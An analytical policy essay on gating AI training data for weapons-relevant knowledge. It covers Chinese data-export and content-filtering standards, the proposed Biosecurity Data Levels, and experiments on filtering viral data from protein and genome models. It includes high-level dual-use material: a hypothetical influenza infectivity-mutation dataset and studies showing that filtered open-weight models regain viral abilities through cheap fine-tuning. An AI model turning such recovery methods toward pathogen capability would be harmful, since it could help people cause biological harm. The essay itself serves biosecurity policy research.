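Free-trade zones publish "negative lists" of data that must go through an official procedure before it can leave the country. Tianjin issued one in May 2024 with 13 categories that require a security assessment, according to Linklaters. Other zones followed, and Beijing may borrow from their lists where its own has gaps. Beijing's rules leave core data, which is too sensitive for these lists, to a stricter national system.

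The 2025 edition of the Beijing Municipal Government's list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, has a chapter on AI training data with two entries. The first covers material that matters to an industry's competitiveness, including source code, test data and data on foundation models. The second covers text, images and audio whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. This second entry largely repeats the statutory definition of important data, so it would not help a company decide whether its virology archive qualifies.

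The chapter on pharmaceuticals is more exact in places. Medical records count as important data when they cover more than 100,000 people, and biometric data when they cover more than 10,000. The US bulk data rule similarly sets thresholds by number of people. The chapter also lists basic research on drug-resistant microbes, which is closer to weapons work than medical records are, but gives graders no numerical threshold for it.

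### What a company must do with important data

A handler of important data must appoint a senior manager responsible for the data's security and set up a body to run security procedures. Before giving the data to another company or having one process it, the handler must assess the risk, agree on the purpose and method in a contract, supervise the recipient, and keep records for three years. Operators of critical infrastructure must also store important data in China, under an article reproduced in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025).

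Every handler of important data must also assess its activities once a year. Rules that took effect on 20 August 2026 specify how. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* reports that companies may do the assessment themselves, have 20 working days to file the report, and must keep it for at least three years. The assessment must cover the risks of aggregating data and the risk that a model memorizes training data and reveals it.

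This is a better starting point for an audit than anything in US export law, because a developer that trains on important data should leave a yearly record. However, under the State Council's regulation, the report describes the type, quantity and purpose of the data but leaves out its contents. It also estimates risk rather than testing whether particular documents stayed out of a training run.

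The fines are modest by the standards of AI companies. A company can be fined up to two million yuan for serious failures in its basic data protection duties, and between two and ten million for violating the rules on core data. A large developer would probably worry more about having its business suspended or its licence revoked. Unlawfully sending important data abroad carries a separate fine and can also lead to suspension.

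### Whether a developer may train on important data in China

None of these rules forbids a Chinese developer from training on important data inside China. The regulation's article on generative AI requires providers to strengthen the security of their training data and deal with risks, but it doesn't name any tier they must leave out. Beijing's export list defines AI training data as the personal information and important data contained in the samples used to train models. This definition implies that companies train on important data, and the list covers only what must happen before that data goes abroad.

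A few provisions could still stop a particular training run. The government can order a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and its decision is final. A company that runs a computer system for a state body may not use the data in it without that body's consent. A contract can limit a recipient to purposes that exclude training. Core data comes under stricter rules, which may restrict training in ways that the public texts do not show. A security review or a contract stops training only if officials or the data's supplier choose to use it for that purpose. The rule on state bodies' systems excludes data by default, but it depends on whose data it is rather than how dangerous it is. China's separate standards on the content of training data require developers to remove some material, but they use a different test.

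The rules are less clear after training. If a model can reproduce important data, publishing its weights could count as sending that data abroad. Annex G does not mention weights, but the standard's general definition of derived data is broad enough that a regulator could try to include them. The duty to assess memorization suggests that officials have noticed the problem.

### A laboratory's virus sequences

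Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has sequenced 20,000 samples of an avian influenza virus from farms across China. It has recorded where each sample came from and how well each variant infects mammalian cells. It has used these results to make a table ranking mutations by their effect on infection. The data is unpublished and includes no state secrets, which fall under other rules.

The laboratory grades the sequences, the infection results and the ranking separately, then together. One sequence from one farm is probably general data. The full collection covers many provinces, with exact locations and complete genomes, so it scores high on region, precision, scale and coverage. The ranking is very small but has the most depth, because it identifies the few mutations that matter.

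If the collection leaked, the laboratory would lose its lead over rival scientists, but that loss alone would not raise the data above the general tier. Someone might also use the ranking to make a more infectious virus. The laboratory could reasonably call that serious harm to the public interest, since the standard gives danger to public health as an example. The data would then be important, a result the biology entry in Annex G supports. But the same data is core if the grader thinks the harm to national security would also be serious, and the files do not contain enough to determine which tier is correct.

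Suppose the laboratory declares the data important and the authorities confirm this. The laboratory must then have a responsible manager, carry out a yearly risk assessment, and pass a security assessment before sending the data to a partner in Singapore. If no authority had told the laboratory that its data was important, or published that such data was, the 2024 rule would have exempted it from applying for the security assessment on the ground that the data was important, though Chinese export control law might still have applied.

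Suppose a laboratory holds virus data classified as important, and an AI company in the same city asks for it to train a model that predicts how mutations change a virus. The laboratory assesses the risk, signs a contract naming that purpose, and records the transfer. The company secures its servers and includes the project in its annual report. Both have followed the published rules for important data, but the model still learns which mutations make the virus more infectious.

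## China's content rules for training data

Chinese data law lets a developer train on the laboratory's virus data, but separate national standards set out what developers should remove from a training set. The test is whether a document contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which in practice mostly means political, discriminatory or unlawful content. These standards are probably the nearest thing to a training-data gate now in operation, with a written category, a filtering duty and pass marks, but they were not designed mainly to address weapons.

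The main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and state research institutes, so some of the companies that must filter their data helped write the rules.

### From source to training set

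Before collecting data from a source, which can be a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the developer must examine a random sample of it. If more than five per cent of the content is illegal and unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer samples each source again and may not train on its data if the content exceeds the same limit.

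A source that passes the test may still contain a good deal of forbidden material, so the developer must also filter all the training data. The standard lets the developer choose its own mix of keywords, classifiers, manual spot checks and other methods. The source test takes less work than filtering and removes the worst websites first.

The developer must also document where its data came from, with collection records for data it gathers itself, contracts for data it buys, and consent records for data its users typed. It may not buy a dataset from a seller who cannot vouch for the dataset's source, quality and safety and provide supporting documents.

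A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers only training data. It repeats the five per cent limit and sets stricter record-keeping rules. Developers must record the address of the page or file each web item came from and, for each item from an outside dataset, the names of the dataset and the organization that supplied it. They must also keep training batches separate and label them so that someone can later trace each batch's contents. Few of the Western disclosures described earlier are nearly this detailed. If Chinese companies actually keep these records, an inspector could check whether a batch contained a particular paper.

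GB/T 45652 requires every source to supply at least one per cent of the data of its type, such as text in one language, so a company can use at most 100 sources for Chinese text. A web crawl covers millions of domains, so a company can only comply by treating the whole crawl, or large parts of it, as one source. But the five per cent limit then applies to the average across all those websites, and a website far over the limit can go undetected until the data is filtered.

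For text, the same standard requires a keyword library, a library of ambiguous terms and a classifier, with separate tools for each language. *Deep Ignorance* similarly combined a word list and a classifier.

Fine-tuning data has a stricter rule. After filtering, it must contain no known risky content, and the developer must promptly delete any intermediate or temporary data that filtering produces. It is unclear from the text whether "intermediate data" includes the documents the filter removed. If it does, a developer could not keep a collection of those documents, which an attacker might steal.

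### Pass marks for filtered data

An appendix to GB/T 45654 sets out a reference method for assessing compliance. It starts with the company's tools. The keyword library should have at least 10,000 terms and the company should update it at least once a week. The assessor then checks the filtered data in two ways:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each kind of data (text, images and so on), and at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks.
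- Software checks at least ten per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent must be free of them.

The human check allows up to 160 bad items in 4,000, twice the rate allowed by the automated check. The drafters presumably expected people to notice things that software misses.

GB/T 45654 gives these figures "for reference", but the main text of GB/T 45652 makes the two sampling checks conditions for compliance. It also adds a check that seems to conflict with them. An assessor draws at least 1,000 processed items, and every one must be clean unless the company has recorded the problem and kept the item out of training. A dataset that barely passed the 96 per cent test would have about 40 bad items in a sample of 1,000, so it would fail.

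A more basic weakness of the automated check is that GB/T 45652 does not require the assessor to use different software from that used for filtering. A company could check its filtered data with the same keyword list and classifier and score close to 100 per cent, because those tools would miss the same documents again and only the human readers would catch them.

These pass marks suit fairly common content. Suppose a regulator added weapons knowledge to the list and, as in the earlier invented example, one document in 10,000 belonged to the new category. An unfiltered training set would be 99.99 per cent clean and would pass both checks, even though the developer had broken the duty to filter. The human readers would probably not see a single restricted item in 4,000.

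A broad definition causes the opposite problem. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* matched 8.42 per cent of the web documents. If a regulator defined the category by that list and the developer counted its web data as one source, that source would exceed the five per cent limit and the developer would have to reject all of it. Anyone reusing the Chinese procedure for weapons knowledge could keep the order of the steps but would need new numbers.

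### What the listed risks cover

"Illegal and unhealthy" sounds hopelessly vague, but GB/T 45654 ties it to a list of risks in an appendix. There are 31 in all.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords needed for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state; promoting terrorism, violence or pornography | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 100 |
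| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; revealing trade secrets | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invading privacy; endangering someone's health | None |
| Failures in specialized services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical answers | None |

The source limit and the training-data filter concern the first 29 risks. The last two apply to what a service tells its users.

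The keyword minimums suggest the drafters' priorities. They total 2,500 terms, all on politics, public morals and discrimination, and the company can choose the other 7,500. These could include pathogen names and nerve-agent precursors, but the standard does not require it.

No entry in the list of 31 risks mentions biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or methods of cyberattack. The output tests in GB/T 45654 don't require questions on these topics either. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and another of at least 500 that the model should refuse, but neither bank has to include, for example, a question about growing a pathogen.

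Some of the general entries might cover weapons knowledge indirectly, most plausibly the one on endangering national security and national interest. Chinese officials do regard weapons-related biology as a security matter, since the criteria for important data mention biological weapons. But the entry is listed under socialist core values, next to harming the national image and inciting separatism, so it seems to target hostile or subversive expression rather than technical material such as the methods section of an influenza paper.

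The terrorism entry covers *promotion* of terrorism or extremism. An extremist group's manual would qualify, probably as much for its slogans as for its recipes. A journal article that gave the same recipe in neutral language would stay in the training set because it doesn't promote terrorism or extremism. A classifier trained on extremist material would probably make the same distinction, because it would learn from tone and vocabulary.

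The rules also include a catch-all for other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations, which covers a document only if another Chinese law bans its content. It may well cover bomb-making instructions, but almost certainly not a published virology paper, which scientists can lawfully publish and libraries can lawfully keep. The entry on endangering another person's health is worded broadly enough to include a poison recipe, but it belongs to a group that otherwise deals with wrongs to particular people, such as defamation and misuse of someone's likeness.

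The standard can treat two copies of the same text differently. A developer could remove a pirated copy of a paper on airborne H5N1 influenza because it infringes copyright, yet keep a lawful copy from the journal's website. The lawful copy passes every test because the developer finds nothing illegal when it samples the journal's domain, and the filter finds no forbidden terms. The paper then goes into the training set with its web address attached, so the company has a record of having trained on it.

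A regulator could still tell companies informally to treat weapons knowledge as a national security risk, and they would probably obey. But a foreign government, an outside auditor or a new Chinese start-up could not learn of that instruction from the published list, so the list does not work as a public definition of dangerous-capability data.

### A call to exclude weapons data

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) does address weapons, in terms close to those needed for a training-data gate. TC260 is the technical committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, and it also administers the two training-data standards. The framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Among its remedies, it calls for developers to select training data strictly, to ensure "exclusion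 of sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as these.

Under the next item in the framework, developers should strengthen security if their training data contains important data. So the committee wanted developers to leave out weapons data, but expected that they might include important data as long as they protected it.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, gives more of the reasoning. It warns that extremists or terrorists could use AI to acquire weapons know-how, as quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. The framework attributes this risk to broad training datasets, which may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and to tools that let a model look things up. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment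 that modern AI training includes dual-use knowledge. Version 2.0 repeats the call to exclude sensitive weapons data.

Excluding the data would address only part of the danger the framework describes, because a filtered model can still use information that a search tool retrieves. Version 2.0 also discusses open-weight models, which criminals could retrain for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer find the framework's remedy for these models unsatisfying because it calls only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

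The bigger problem for a developer is that nobody has defined "sensitive data." The term might cover only secret weapons designs, which a web crawl would seldom pick up, or it might include every paper on how viruses spread. The first version's recommendation has no list, threshold or test, so two conscientious companies could follow it and remove entirely different documents. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as guidance, not a binding regulation.

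The timing suggests that the committee did not see the recommendation as urgent. It published the first framework in September 2024, and the government issued the two training-data standards in April 2025. No one added a weapons category in the seven months between. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, shows that the draft listed the same 29 risks as the final rules.

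The drafters did make other changes. The final version requires developers to remove risky content, whereas the draft mainly required them to identify it and record what they found. The minimum sample for checking an item's records also rose from 100 to 1,000. The committee may have thought a weapons category was too hard to define or outside its main concern. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

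### The force of a recommended standard

Both training-data standards are recommended rather than mandatory, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from one, even where the text uses "shall". China can make AI standards mandatory, and a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists the standard for labelling AI-generated content as mandatory and GB/T 45654 as recommended.

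GB/T 45654 has practical force mainly through the registration of AI services. Interim measures issued in 2023 by the CAC (the internet regulator) and six other government bodies require public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard is aimed mainly at such services and supports filing, registration and testing. An official reviewing an application therefore has a ready-made list of things to ask for. A company can in theory show that its service is safe in some other way, but few would want to try, because the agency they would have to convince also decides whether they can launch.

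Registration also limits who the standard covers. Both standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. A company that trains a model for its own chemists offers nothing to the public. A company that only posts weights for download is not clearly a provider either, although anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights would be.

There is little evidence about compliance. Geopolitechs quotes the standards committee's statement that companies had already "widely practised" the earlier technical document on which GB/T 45654 is based. The committee was assessing its own rules, and its statement describes practice before the current standard existed. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. Neither source gives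 a failure rate or an example of a company that had to discard a dataset.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. If that is right, they will probably filter for the risks that officials check and do little about the rest. A weapons category in the official list might then change their behaviour quite quickly, and seems much more likely to do so than a sentence in a framework that nobody checks.

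### Standards under way in 2026

The recommendation could still become a rule. Sheehan and Singer note that the committee published a plan for turning the first framework into technical standards only four months after the framework itself, and they expect China to turn frameworks into standards faster than the United States would. In May 2026 the committee's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

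The projects made public so far are about how people use AI. China Briefing describes a draft, released in July 2026, for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) orders work on 29 mandatory standards, including one named in its title on the basic safety of AI agent applications. That standard would have more legal force than GB/T 45654. However, no published standard yet appears to define the exclusion of weapons data or set a test for it.

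Another part of the government is encouraging companies and agencies to build more training datasets. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman 2026) describes a June 2026 plan for datasets in 19 sectors, including healthcare and scientific research, and in five newer fields, including bio-manufacturing. The technical standards for such datasets, issued in August 2025, bar the same four kinds of content that GB/T 45654 filters out: violations of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights.

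The dataset standards also rank datasets by sensitivity. Material from an organization's internal systems is rated highly sensitive, while specialist knowledge from academic papers is rated low-sensitivity. US export law similarly distinguishes unpublished from published information. Under the Chinese ranking, a collection of journal articles on how influenza adapts to mammals would be low-sensitivity data, suitable for training a model.

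## Biological data tiers based on what a model could learn

Bloomfield and colleagues have designed a classification regime that grades data by what an AI model could learn from it, which neither US export law nor Chinese data law does. The tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), appeared in two papers in February 2026, one of them in *Science*. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the proposal to a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA safety. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but the paper itself reports only that they endorsed data controls to keep people from using AI for harm such as developing bioweapons.

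The tiers are meant mainly for biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Some work much like a chatbot but predict the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. A biologist might use one to guess which mutations would disable a protein. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern.

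### Five tiers

| Tier | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the list below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None (monitoring is optional) |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families able to cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Proof of identity |
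| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

BDL-1 consists mostly of plain sequences and protein structures. The higher tiers consist mostly of functional data, which records what a virus does, such as how tightly a variant binds to a cell. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data higher because they think cells and bodies are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour reliably from its genome alone.

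The Beijing laboratory in the earlier example would probably find these tiers easier to apply than degrees of harm to national security. Its 20,000 influenza sequences would be BDL-1 on their own. If the laboratory linked them to its infection results, they would probably be BDL-3, because influenza belongs to a family of viruses that infects humans. The short table of mutations that most increase infection could be BDL-4. Because linking two datasets can raise their tier, this system deals with part of the compilation problem.

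The tier definitions are still loose. Each tier above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to let a model learn certain things. Later in the paper, Bloomfield and colleagues criticize US policy on dual-use research for relying on scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated" to come out of an experiment, because non-experts then have to apply a vague standard. They call the examples in their own tiers preliminary and want the general wording replaced with named viral families, types of data and quantities.

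### Using data without taking it away

Each higher tier adds controls to those of the tier below. At BDL-1, the organization that holds the data would log who takes what, limit how much anyone can download, and look for odd behaviour, such as a researcher copying a lot of data the week before leaving their job. At BDL-2, it would add physical security keys and hidden watermarks that help officials trace a leaked copy.

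Data at BDL-3 and BDL-4 would be stored in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets researchers use records without exporting them. A researcher first gets approval for a project and signs an agreement about its purpose, then sends code to the environment, which runs it on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection. Someone checks the results before they are released. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY.

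For AI training, Bloomfield and colleagues would add measures against extracting training data from a model and forbid researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This rule would avoid the argument over whether weights count as technical data, because it treats a model trained on such data as potentially hazardous itself.

Existing environments of this kind were not built for large training runs, so they would need special computing clusters or agreements with big cloud companies. Some of the proposed tools are also immature. Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits a sequence, and hiding sensitive data from a system's own administrators throughout a research project may be impossible, as the paper acknowledges.

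### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules and revise them regularly. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review that classification by a guaranteed deadline, though the paper does not specify its length. The Board or a subgroup of its members would review the more worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal decisions to an independent body.

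The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. The committees can take months to decide on a request, and they have made decisions that scientists found arbitrary and could hardly challenge. The NIH would also be poorly placed to judge American biomedical research, because it funds much of it. And many of its safety rules bind only the institutions it funds, whereas the Board's rules would also apply to private companies.

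Deadlines and appeals should also help the scheme survive a First Amendment challenge. Its access rules would settle who may see restricted details, a question officials never resolved for the H5N1 papers.

The Board would govern only newly created data, before its general release, which is the scheme's most important limit as a gate on training data. Viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. The scheme also controls access to data without generally banning training on it. A laboratory with BDL-3 data could let an AI company use it for an approved project inside a secure environment.

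Where the scheme applies, it avoids most of the problems with filters, because a web crawler cannot collect data that nobody has posted. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* connects the data to the training run more directly. It proposes a review of a biological model's risks and benefits before the model is built, if the plan is to train it on sensitive data or if it can reasonably be expected to have a dangerous capability. The paper recommends a narrow trigger because most biological models so far pose no substantial risk. A review like this could cover old public data as well as new data if its definition of "sensitive" included both.

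### Models trained without viruses

The tiers rest on the assumption that a model gains capabilities closely related to the information in its training data. If a model could learn how human viruses behave from data on bacteria and yeast, restricting the virus data would achieve little. Developers of two biological models have left virus data out of training, and their results mostly support the assumption.

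ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which describes its open version, states that the developer removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins. So a developer has already used a legal list to help decide what to leave out of training, although no law required it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that removing the viral proteins made the model noticeably worse on tests related to viruses.

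*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes training Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. The training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect a human virus's fitness, though it kept its ability with other viruses. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that researchers used the model to design phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs killed their hosts.

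Both developers had to decide for themselves what to remove. Pannu complains that without expert guidance on which data is risky, developers "make their best guess".

Anyone can download Evo 2, so Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The fine-tuned model predicted viral sequences outside its training data better than the original did, and better than a copy fine-tuned on phages, so the improvement came from the content of the data and not just from extra training. Although the fine-tuning data included no sequences from the COVID-19 virus, the model could also identify variants of that virus that escape immunity, but only somewhat better than chance.

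This experiment cannot show how much of the lost ability came back, because nobody has an Evo 2 trained on the full data to compare it with. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites the experiment and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that filtering slows or deters an adversary but does not block one when the data is public and the weights are open.

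Some uses of viral data don't require a trained model. *ViroBench* (2026) compares AI models with older methods, including BLAST, a program that searches a database for similar sequences. At identifying a virus's host, BLAST scored 91.9 and 69.4 under two ways of dividing the data, while DNABERT-S, a model whose training included diverse viral data, scored 80.6 and 46.3. A rule that restricted only training would still let people search the data with BLAST, whereas access controls would cover them too.

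### The protein-model experiment

The most careful test of the assumption so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026 by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. (Maiwald also co-wrote the BDL paper.) They trained protein models from scratch with and without viral data, which gave them the comparison the Evo 2 experiment lacked.

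A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers write as a string of letters. During training, the team hid 15 per cent of the letters and had the model predict them. The training data came from a public collection of nearly 50 million sequences, and the team made four filtered versions of it. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did and more:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
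|---|---|---|
| Proteins from viral families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viral families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The second filter removes roughly the sequences that would be BDL-1 if they were new. The team also defined two narrower groups, influenza A and "viral pathogens of concern", for testing only. The second group consists of the human viruses named on US select-agent lists or on the export-control list of the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. Software matched most of the names to a standard database of organisms, but the team had to add nine by hand, remove one false match, and add three hantaviruses whose records listed no human host. A specialist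 can evidently turn a legal list of pathogens into a filter for sequence data in about a day, because each sequence, unlike ordinary text, already has a label naming its organism.

The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. The team had the resources to train only three models at the largest size, one on the full data and two with the broadest filters.

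Every filtered model was worse than its unfiltered counterpart at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The gap widened with each increase in model size, because the unfiltered models improved quickly and the filtered ones slowly. Earlier experiments with language models found the same pattern.

The second test is closer to what worries biosecurity experts. The models had to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team compared each ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Filtering did no clear harm at the smaller sizes, but it reduced the average score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on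 all other proteins. A third test measured how well the models could tell which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering again caused a loss on viral proteins that grew with model size, while the largest filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on all other proteins.

Broader filters had a larger effect, but with steeply diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the loss on viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6. Even the broadest filter barely worsened predictions about non-viral proteins, so a developer who is not interested in viruses loses very little by choosing it.

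### Most of the loss in one viral family

The loss in performance varied widely between viral families. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the loss in predicting hidden letters, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. This is partly because retroviruses made up at least 18 per cent of the viral sequences in the test set, though they were only about 3 per cent of those that the filter removed. But retroviruses also stood out in the mutation test, as the only family for which the team could be confident of any loss. Performance on the influenza family barely fell in that test, by 0.018 on average over nine sets of measurements.

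Filtering tended to reduce performance more on virus families that the unfiltered model had handled well, and that model was best at retroviruses. These models use the ESM-2 design, which is known to be fairly weak on viruses in general, so the unfiltered model may have had little skill with influenza for filtering to remove.

This is a problem for tiers based on perceived danger. Removing viral data mainly made the model worse at retroviruses, and most of the retroviral proteins in the study were outside the group of pathogens of concern. A biosecurity expert would rank influenza near the top because it has caused pandemics, but a model that has become worse at HIV proteins is not much safer with respect to pandemic influenza. If a Pathogen Data Board set its tiers by danger alone, it could heavily restrict data that adds little to a model and leave data that adds a good deal unrestricted.

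Restricting influenza data may still be useful despite this result. A better model might learn much more from the same sequences, and the experiment removed only sequences, not the functional data that makes up most of BDL-3 and BDL-4. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on those upper tiers, which matter most in the proposal. The Board would have to measure what each type of data adds to current models, and repeat this as the models improve. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for this kind of testing and describe their tiers as hypotheses.

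### Restoring the ability for under $80

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every model size, average performance on viral proteins returned to the level of the unfiltered models. On the performance measure that cost the most to restore, the largest model took between $47 and $79 of rented computing time and the 650-million-parameter model took about $15. The two smallest models had already recovered on that measure when the team first checked. Performance on other proteins fell slightly, by much less than performance on viral proteins rose.

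The cost rises with model size, and the authors think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But the most widely used biological models are small, and almost anyone can afford $80. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the right sequences, which is close to nothing for viral proteins because most of their sequences are public.

The study has several limitations. The team trained each model only once and used a single design. They also stopped training well before the point where the original ESM-2 training ended, while the effect of filtering was still growing. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to make a dangerous virus.

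The result is discouraging for a gate on training data, because an open model trained without viral proteins can be fine-tuned on them in an afternoon. It is much less discouraging for BDLs, because the attack relies on freely available data and the tiers are meant to keep new data from becoming freely available. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing models openly is less worrying if the data needed for fine-tuning is controlled. It is too late to control viral sequences this way, since the main collections are already public, but functional data that laboratories have yet to produce could still be controlled.

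### Slower work in an outbreak

The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic provide the best argument against the tiers. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from the University of Virginia, reviews that period. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even the first genome would have needed managed access, as BDL-1 data.

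Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. According to the commentary, somebody still has to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide this about a respiratory virus of uncertain scope, possibly before the panel had ever met.

One solution is to reverse the default, so that data about any newly discovered human virus stays open unless the Board acts to restrict it. That would remove the delay but worsen another weakness, which is that data released during an outbreak stays public afterwards. The viruses that cause outbreaks are the ones whose functional data the tiers are supposed to protect, so after a few more epidemics, a large share of what BDL-4 was meant to cover could be public. Faster vaccines may justify this loss, but it limits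 how much the scheme could ever protect.

### Costs to open science

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the main way to keep a capability out of a biological model is to exclude large amounts of data, but that the most competitive AI systems use all the data they can get. The protein experiment addresses part of this objection, because models trained without viral data performed just as well on everything else. But those models are less useful to people who study viruses, including vaccine designers.

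The framework would give those people access through secure environments. These are expensive to run, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories could use for a fee. They also suggest that tiers could improve the quality of biological datasets by forcing scientists to standardize them. That seems optimistic, since *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* describes standardization as an inherent challenge in biology because organisms and experiments vary so much.

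The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Pannu, presents the framework as restricting only the most dangerous functional data. That is a fair description of the top two tiers, but BDL-1 as written would include a new sequence from a virus that infects tomatoes. The controls at that tier are light, mostly logs and download limits, and a plant scientist might hardly notice them. They would still end anonymous downloading for a large body of ordinary research, and the protein experiment gives little reason to restrict data on tomato viruses.

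### Data in other countries

A US statute would not bind a laboratory in another country, and one open database abroad could undo the restriction. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect cooperation because no country gains from the spread of these capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreeing on how to share data. That project aimed to make data public, so it is weak evidence that countries could agree to restrict data.

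Some governments may also hold data that outsiders never see. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that state-controlled and proprietary datasets make it hard for anyone else to know what a model could do after further training. Important virus data held in China could be one such dataset, and American tiers would not affect a developer there that trained on it.

Even so, partial adoption would probably help. Functional data comes from skilled people doing costly experiments, so fewer laboratories can produce it than can fine-tune a model. If the countries with most of those laboratories had similar rules, an amateur would find much less to download.

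### Models that generalize

The tiers would need a deeper revision if models could work out how viruses behave from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and note that several models already predict viral fitness without functional data. The phages designed with Evo 2 also suggest that it is a risk. If that ability extends to human viruses, the public sequence databases would already hold much of what an attacker needs, and restricting functional data would protect less than the framework assumes.

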